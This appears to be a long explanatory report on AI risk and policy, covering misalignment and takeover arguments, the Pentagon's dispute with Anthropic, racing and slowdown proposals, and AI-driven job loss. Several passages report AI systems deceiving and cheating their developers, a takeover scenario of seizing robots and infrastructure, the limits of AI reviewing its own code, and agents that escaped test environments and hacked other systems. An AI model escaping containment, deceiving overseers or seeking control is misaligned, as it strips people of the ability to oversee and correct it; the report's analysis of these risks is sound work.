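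As a partial safeguard, Anthropic uses Claude to review code that Claude has written. In a retrospective check, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. It is useful against ordinary mistakes but offers weaker protection against misalignment, because the reviewer may share a flaw that the writer acquired in training. Partly for this reason, CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers.

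AI could also speed up the research that makes AI safer. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 per cent, after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

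In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants shared a concern that people would understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and would have less time to react to the results. They broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and justified preparation, but they differed widely on how likely it was, and some expected progress to level off early. The report also warns that an acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, leaving a government unaware of it until the resulting systems began to act outside the company.

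Anthropic stresses that AI cannot yet design its own successors and may never do so. The company is unsure whether alignment would keep up if AI gained this ability. The Decoder's article *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic fears misalignment, though rare at first, could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people could no longer control the systems.

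### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei makes the security argument by imagining that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. A national security adviser would have to ask what this country wanted and what it could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, quotes Amodei as saying that if it chose to, the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". Its people would have no bodies, but they could seize control of existing robots and connected infrastructure, or design new machines.

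Amodei argues that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of them will be persistent and destructive, and that the harm they can do grows with the system's ability. He rejects the view that trained systems simply do as people ask, because existing models already deceive and cheat in ways their developers did not want. He also rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Hostile intentions in the AI itself are only one of the five dangers he draws from the thought experiment. Two others involve people using obedient AI for destruction or conquest, and the last two are economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change.

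Amodei doubts that well-behaved AI systems could restrain a rogue one the way states restrain one another. Developers use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models, so they may fail in similar ways at the same time. Even a small number of rogue copies could do great damage if attack is easier than defence.

The thought experiment shows how high the stakes would be if such a system existed and turned hostile, but it does not help estimate how likely either is.

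Security institutions have begun to plan for threats from misaligned AI. In March 2025, about 30 people, including Canadian security and intelligence officials, worked through scenarios at an Ottawa workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists loss of control to a rogue superintelligence among the resulting risks, alongside attacks by malicious users and war between AI powers. They chose the scenarios to expose neglected dangers and did not estimate how likely each was.

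*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, relates misaligned AI to a formula that security planners already use: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Planners normally treat the threat as an enemy and weak oversight as a vulnerability the enemy might exploit. But when an AI system is sufficiently autonomous, weak oversight can itself create the threat, and a planner who looks only for hostile people would miss it.

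### How the same argument gives 33 per cent or 1 per cent

Suppose two analysts agree on the five steps listed at the start of this section. One gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. The other gives each step a 40 per cent chance, which makes the chance of all five about 1 per cent. They differ by a factor of two on each step and by a factor of 32 on the conclusion, though neither needs to hold an extreme view on any step.

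In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, a figure he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith's do. Treating the steps as independent can cause a large error, because one unknown fact may affect them all. Suppose an analyst thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance if it is hard and a 30 per cent chance if it is easy. The chance of all five is then 59 per cent in the hard case and about 0.2 per cent in the easy case, which averages to about 30 per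 cent. If the analyst instead averaged the chances for each step first, getting 60 per cent, and then multiplied the five together, the result would be only about 8 per cent.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the result. If a system did visible harm early on, its operators might take away its access, making the later steps less likely.

The choice of steps also affects the estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem pushes estimates down, because he asked how disaster might happen instead of what lasting safety would require. If safety needed five achievements, each with an 80 per cent chance, multiplying those chances would give a 33 per cent chance of safety and a 67 per cent chance of failure. Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into stages can mislead, but replied that leaving it whole can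 hide how many things have to be true. He added an appendix that reframed the argument with fewer premises. Readers of a single figure for AI catastrophe should therefore check which steps produced it, and whether those were steps toward disaster or conditions for safety.

### The steps critics reject

Hardly anyone disputes that training sometimes gives an AI system the wrong objective. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts this, and he lists no objection to Carlsmith's premise that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he disputes the step from a wrong objective to a catastrophic one. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

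Carlsmith and others appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity. In Thorstad's view, no known case of goal misgeneralisation shows anything close to that indifference, and many of the cases involve very simple systems.

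Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run trials. When Thorstad gave the model the same aim and asked whether it would do this, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand an instruction better than Russell's machine does, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act after heavy training on rewards. Even people who know what is right don't always do it, and the robot in 2017 failed because of what it had learned to do.

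Amodei partly shares Thorstad's doubt because he thinks models have a wide range of humanlike motives rather than a single fixed goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with him in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz argues that power is just as useful to an agent with many goals, and he expects the humanlike complexity to fade as systems become more capable. Evidence from today's models cannot settle the disagreement, because it concerns how much stronger models would behave.

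Another objection is that advanced AI may fail erratically, which would make it bad at carrying out a long takeover plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error was systematic (the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect from a wrong goal) and how much was erratic (scattered wrong answers). Failures became more erratic the longer leading models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, however, so the finding does not show that larger systems would fail the same way.

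Other critics deny that such powerful systems are coming soon, or believe that ordinary safeguards would stop a faulty one before it did much harm. Some accept that AI might disempower people but deny that this would necessarily be catastrophic.

The objections to the power-seeking argument don't apply to the army's AI planner. Even without seeking power, it could start a nuclear war if officers who had learned to trust it followed its recommendation for the fastest way to win a border clash.

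## The case that rivals and misuse matter more, and the dispute over slowing down

Many national security specialists accept that AI systems can learn the wrong objectives, but they put hostile states and human attackers first because these already exist and intend harm. An army that relies on an AI planner, for example, has to worry about its enemy's planner as well as its own. If these specialists are right, a country that slows its AI development for safety could end up less safe.

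### Why attackers and rivals might come first

Misuse requires only a capable system and someone who wants to do harm with it, while the argument that misaligned AI could cause a disaster depends on several steps. The security practitioners who ranked misuse first did so before attacks rose sharply in the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the spring rate. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported suspicions that AI played a part in many of them.

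These figures show a heavier burden on defenders rather than a new kind of catastrophe. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

Slowing the best models would not take away the ones attackers already have, and it might delay better defences. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. But a slowdown would also delay more dangerous models, so its effect on security depends heavily on who gets each new ability first. Anthropic revealed in April that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios'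 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Holding back such a model gives defenders time to repair the software, so people who worry mainly about misuse can support that kind of caution.

The argument about rival states is different, because a government cannot hold back another government's model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four OpenAI researchers, illustrates the danger with submarines. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because the enemy can't find them. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The last of twelve planned American submarines would then face detection methods that its designers did not expect until about fifty years after its retirement. A country that reached those methods first could threaten its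 rival's ability to strike back. The paper does not forecast when, or whether, such an acceleration would happen.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, and they use the estimate to argue that a halt must cover every country.

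The value of a six-month lead is less clear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A six-month lead would therefore help little if the military took three years to adopt a new model.

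### The Pentagon's choice of speed

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, set out to shorten that delay. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He ordered officials to clear obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and data sharing as if the country were at war. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the strategy's seven leading projects develops AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another gives three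 million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

The Decoder reports that the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, and that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), a US think tank, compared US and Chinese methods and judged this approach a plausible way to overtake China. It argued that the United States could learn, integrate and replace systems faster instead of matching China's state-led mobilisation.

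A critic writing in Inkstick objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology and ignores reliability and performance. That is a little too strong, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on its mission. But he gave no estimate of either risk in the comparison he asked officials to accept. Which risk is greater surely depends on the use. Imperfect alignment does little harm in a program that drafts routine letters, and the department can correct mistakes afterwards. In a planner that recommends which radars to destroy, it could start a war. A single rule for both encourages officers who have come to trust AI in office work to trust it with very different decisions.

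### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also directed officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that the company agree within three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March an official ordered its removal within 180 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows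 Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that the government normally reserves that authority for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic went to two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by law. Anthropic said it was considering further review. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, called the ruling troubling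 because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

The main disagreement was over who decides what the military may do with AI, not whether Claude follows instructions. A defender of the department can argue that elected officials, bound by law, should make that decision, and that the military can't plan around a supplier's private rules. A defender of Anthropic can reply that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that a company may decline to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous.

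The case also shows what caution can cost a company. Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk, and a competitor that accepted the department's terms could take the work. But the loss has not ruined Anthropic. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters and a stock market listing on the way.

### A race between two states

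A simple game illustrates when caution helps or hurts a state. Two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful state gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

Under these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies, none of which could slow down alone.

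The calculation changes if racing might cause a disaster that hurts both states, such as a loss of control over AI. Let L be each state's expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to that state. Each state loses L if one or both race. The table gives State A's payoff first and State B's second.

| Choices | No shared loss | Shared loss of 0.5 | Shared loss of 2 |
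|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B careful | 4, 1 | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 |
| A careful, B races | 1, 4 | 0.5, 3.5 | −1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

With a loss of 0.5, racing is still better in every case. With a loss of 2, a state whose rival is careful gets 3 by being careful too but only 2 by racing. A state that races alone gets 4 minus the loss, which falls below 3 once the loss exceeds 1.

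But if one state races, the other does better by racing too, whatever the value of L. It gets 2 − L if it races and 1 − L if it is careful. When L is greater than 1, there are therefore two stable outcomes, mutual care and mutual racing, because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

How much a state must trust the other before choosing care depends on the loss, L. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff from care exceeds its expected payoff from racing by pL − 1, so care is the better choice when p is greater than 1/L. At a loss of 2, the state must be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will be careful. At a loss of 4, it must be more than 25 per cent sure, and at a loss of 1.25, more than 80 per cent.

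Two governments with the same values could therefore make opposite choices because they judge the danger or each other differently. People who put rivals first may think that L is small, and may also think that winning is worth more than the table shows. If a lone racer got 6 instead of 4, L would have to exceed 3 before mutual care became stable, so the result depends partly on Bauschard's question of how much a lead is worth. But the game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the expected loss from two racers exceeded the loss from one by more than 1, a government would do better to take care even if its rival raced.

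*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no choice. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus that level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

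When two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. A larger lead does allow more caution, as those who fear losing it believe, but in this example halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

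In the model, extra teams can raise the danger, and so can better information about each team's skill. The second result concerns information about skill rather than precautions, so it isn't an argument against safety inspections. But inspections that revealed how close the competitors were could tempt them to take more risk.

### Proposals to slow down

People who want to slow AI have to make racing less attractive or give each side reason to trust the other. Their proposals range from building the tools for a slowdown to banning most large-scale training.

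In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but most of their staff did not sign it. A tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though senior people signed at a higher rate.

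The letter would not limit anything by itself and names no inspector, because the signers wanted the option to slow down later. This helped them gather support from people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down. It also means the effort could produce tools that no government ever uses. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft for a technology that experts think might destroy civilisation. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately.

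Amodei went further in September, when Amodei proposed three steps that could proceed out of order:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Banks already work with embedded supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
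- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to working with the outside evaluators and has since begun doing so.

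His November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the limit would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If AI research becomes very fast, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year in which each model helps build its successor, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

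A plan like this could fail in several ways. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. Companies outside the agreement could gain on those inside it. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all under rules designed by the leading company. Anthropic's conduct gives some support to that concern. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This suggests that a voluntary commitment has done little so far to slow development, though it does not prove bad faith, because a company that stopped alone would lose its place to others.

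Amodei rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable, and he believes careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want a halt, but only to the development of superintelligence. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists and the public had given enough support to end the halt, who would inspect companies, or which systems count as superintelligent. Without a measurable limit, a developer could build a superintelligent system before anyone agreed that it counted as one.

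Scher and colleagues tried to fill those gaps with a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is severe, since by their estimates training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum, and training OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could still use existing models.

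Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Assuming 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a hidden group of 16 would pass the lower limit in about two weeks but would take about four years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that restriction.

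Inspections under such a treaty could raise each state's confidence that the other was being careful. Sanctions that lowered a lone racer's payoff by more than 1 would make racing alone unattractive even to a government that thought the shared danger was zero.

The draft is also the most fragile of these proposals. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms also let developers get more ability from the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe one year may be dangerous the next. Controlling the research ideas behind those algorithms is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the US lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also say the political will does not yet exist. How many deaths a delay might cause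 or prevent is a separate question, which depends on the medical benefits of AI.

### What companies and governments have done

Companies have shown that they can stop briefly without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Because the pause was short and dealt with a specific containment fault, it is weak evidence that a company would stop for months while its competitors continued.

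During that pause, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that frontier model developers should establish: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord sets no limit on speed and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

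American states have passed binding rules, mostly about disclosure, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027 New York will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. These laws may reveal that a company is moving recklessly, but their main requirements do not limit how fast it moves.

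The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission could block a dangerous product but would have less power over testing, when those escapes happened.

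Binding limits face resistance from both industry and government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter in favour of freely available models days before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared. Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same day the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's five principles met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

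Even so, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each government learn a little more about the other's conduct. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill to address public anxiety about AI, though Trump could veto it.

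## The case that AI will displace workers quickly and widely

None of the proposals for slowing AI would stop employers from replacing staff with models already on sale. In the best-known forecast of job losses, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years.

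### The forecasts

Amodei's two figures measure different things, since a junior consultant who loses a job and retrains as a nurse counts towards the lost half of entry-level jobs but not towards unemployment. His forecast runs to May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material effect of AI on it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Amodei had written in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

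Dario Amodei's emphasis has shifted more than once. In May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal, not less, as steam engines became more efficient. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, he said, people will do the other 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a big disruption, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The following month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss may be intrinsic to the technology.

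One of Amodei's earlier predictions gives some idea of how far to trust him on timing. Early in 2025 he said that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote only about 20 to 40 per cent of the code at most other businesses. Amodei was right about what the technology could do but expected it to be widely used too soon, and a forecast about jobs depends on both capability and adoption.

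Other prominent people share his concern. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) counts Altman, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the economist Anton Korinek among those alarmed. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has called mass unemployment caused by AI a potential crisis. Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned in a report that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, more than half of all American jobs.

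Tawil breaks the alarmed view into three premises: AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. The first premise has the best evidence. In GDPval, a test OpenAI built from real tasks in 44 occupations, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model as good as or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. The third premise is harder to defend, because new jobs have followed every earlier wave of automation.

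### Why the usual recovery might fail

Amodei accepts that Americans moved into other jobs as machines took over farm work, but he would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat with AI. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Machines at first helped farmers with parts of the work, which raised their output and pay, and eventually did nearly all of it. Farm employment shrank to a few per cent of the workforce, and people moved into factories and later offices.

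He points first to the speed of AI progress. In about two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. Farming declined over generations, so many families could adjust by sending their children into other work, but a 45-year-old accountant displaced by AI couldn't adjust that way.

AI also affects many occupations at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so recruits could switch between these fields if AI disrupted only one, but not if it disrupted all three. The same breadth may make AI good at whatever new jobs appear, which is why Amodei calls it a general substitute for human labour.

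Older machines also left gaps for people to fill. If a worker has to load a widget-making machine, and loading takes 1 per cent of the effort of making the widgets by hand, each worker can make 100 times as many. But AI developers look for such gaps in their models and train the next version to close them, so the part of a job left to people may not last long.

Amodei's most contentious argument is that AI is steadily progressing from mediocre to excellent work in every profession. He fears that this will hurt people of lower intellectual ability wherever they work, and that retraining won't help them. But McCrory describes AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, which doesn't fit such steady progress.

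Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that people can still gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei answers that people may then still have work but not decent pay. If an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work for 50 cents, a customer who doesn't care who does it will not pay the translator much more than that. The trouble of dealing with a person could make the translator not worth hiring even at that price.

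### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives economists' usual account of why automation has not led to mass unemployment. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which is the displacement effect. They also lower costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Other innovations create new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

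They measure demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. It equals the value that firms add multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an insurer adds $100 million of value a year and pays 60 per cent of it to staff, a wage bill of $60 million. AI then takes over part of the claims work, and the staff's share falls to 50 per cent. If cheaper insurance attracts enough business to raise value added to $120 million, the wage bill returns to $60 million. If value added reaches only $105 million, the wage bill falls to $52.5 million. New tasks for staff would then have to raise their share to about 57 per cent to make up the loss.

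A mediocre technology can be worse for workers than a brilliant one, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces doesn't lower prices enough to create much new demand.

History supports the reinstatement effect. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker in the last three decades they studied than in earlier ones. So the balance had begun to shift against workers before today's AI models existed.

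### How demand decides the outcome

The productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a product by a share s, and the price falls by the same share. Each unit then needs (1 − s) times as much labour as before, and customers buy (1 − s)^(−e) times as many units. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

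employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if AI cuts labour per unit by 30% | Employment if AI cuts labour per unit by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 16% | Falls 68% |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises 20% | Rises 216% |

With an elasticity of 1, the lower price attracts exactly enough customers to keep everyone employed. Amodei's remark about the Jevons paradox describes this case. When AI does 90 per cent of a job, people keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. That is plausible for software but not for tax returns, because a household needs only one a year at any price.

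Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four automated checkouts and one supervisor. Shoppers don't buy more groceries because a machine scans them, so the elasticity of demand is close to zero and three of the four jobs disappear. Mechanised looms similarly reduced the wages and number of hand weavers sharply in the early nineteenth century.

The formula may understate job losses, because prices rarely fall as much as the need for labour does. If wages make up 60 per cent of a firm's costs and the AI is free, cutting labour by 30 per cent lowers costs by only 18 per cent. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 1.8, not 1, to keep employment steady. But the formula covers only one product, so it leaves out jobs created elsewhere. Customers who save money on insurance, for example, may spend it at restaurants, which then hire more staff.

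### If AI can do the new work too

The formula assumes that people do the extra work when demand grows. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) drops that assumption in a simulation where 300 human job seekers compete with AI systems for jobs at 25 firms. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more employment, human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points because AI took many of the openings. At an elasticity of 8, the increase nearly disappeared.

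Making AI more expensive did not protect workers in Fofanah's simulation. With an elasticity of 2, AI that cost 70 per cent of a human wage raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, while AI that cost as much as a person raised it by 9.2. Only the cheaper AI led firms to expand, which created openings for people as well. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody and all the losses came from people they never hired, so a ban on dismissals would not have helped. Fofanah held wages fixed and used invented parameters, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but does not estimate effects in a real economy.

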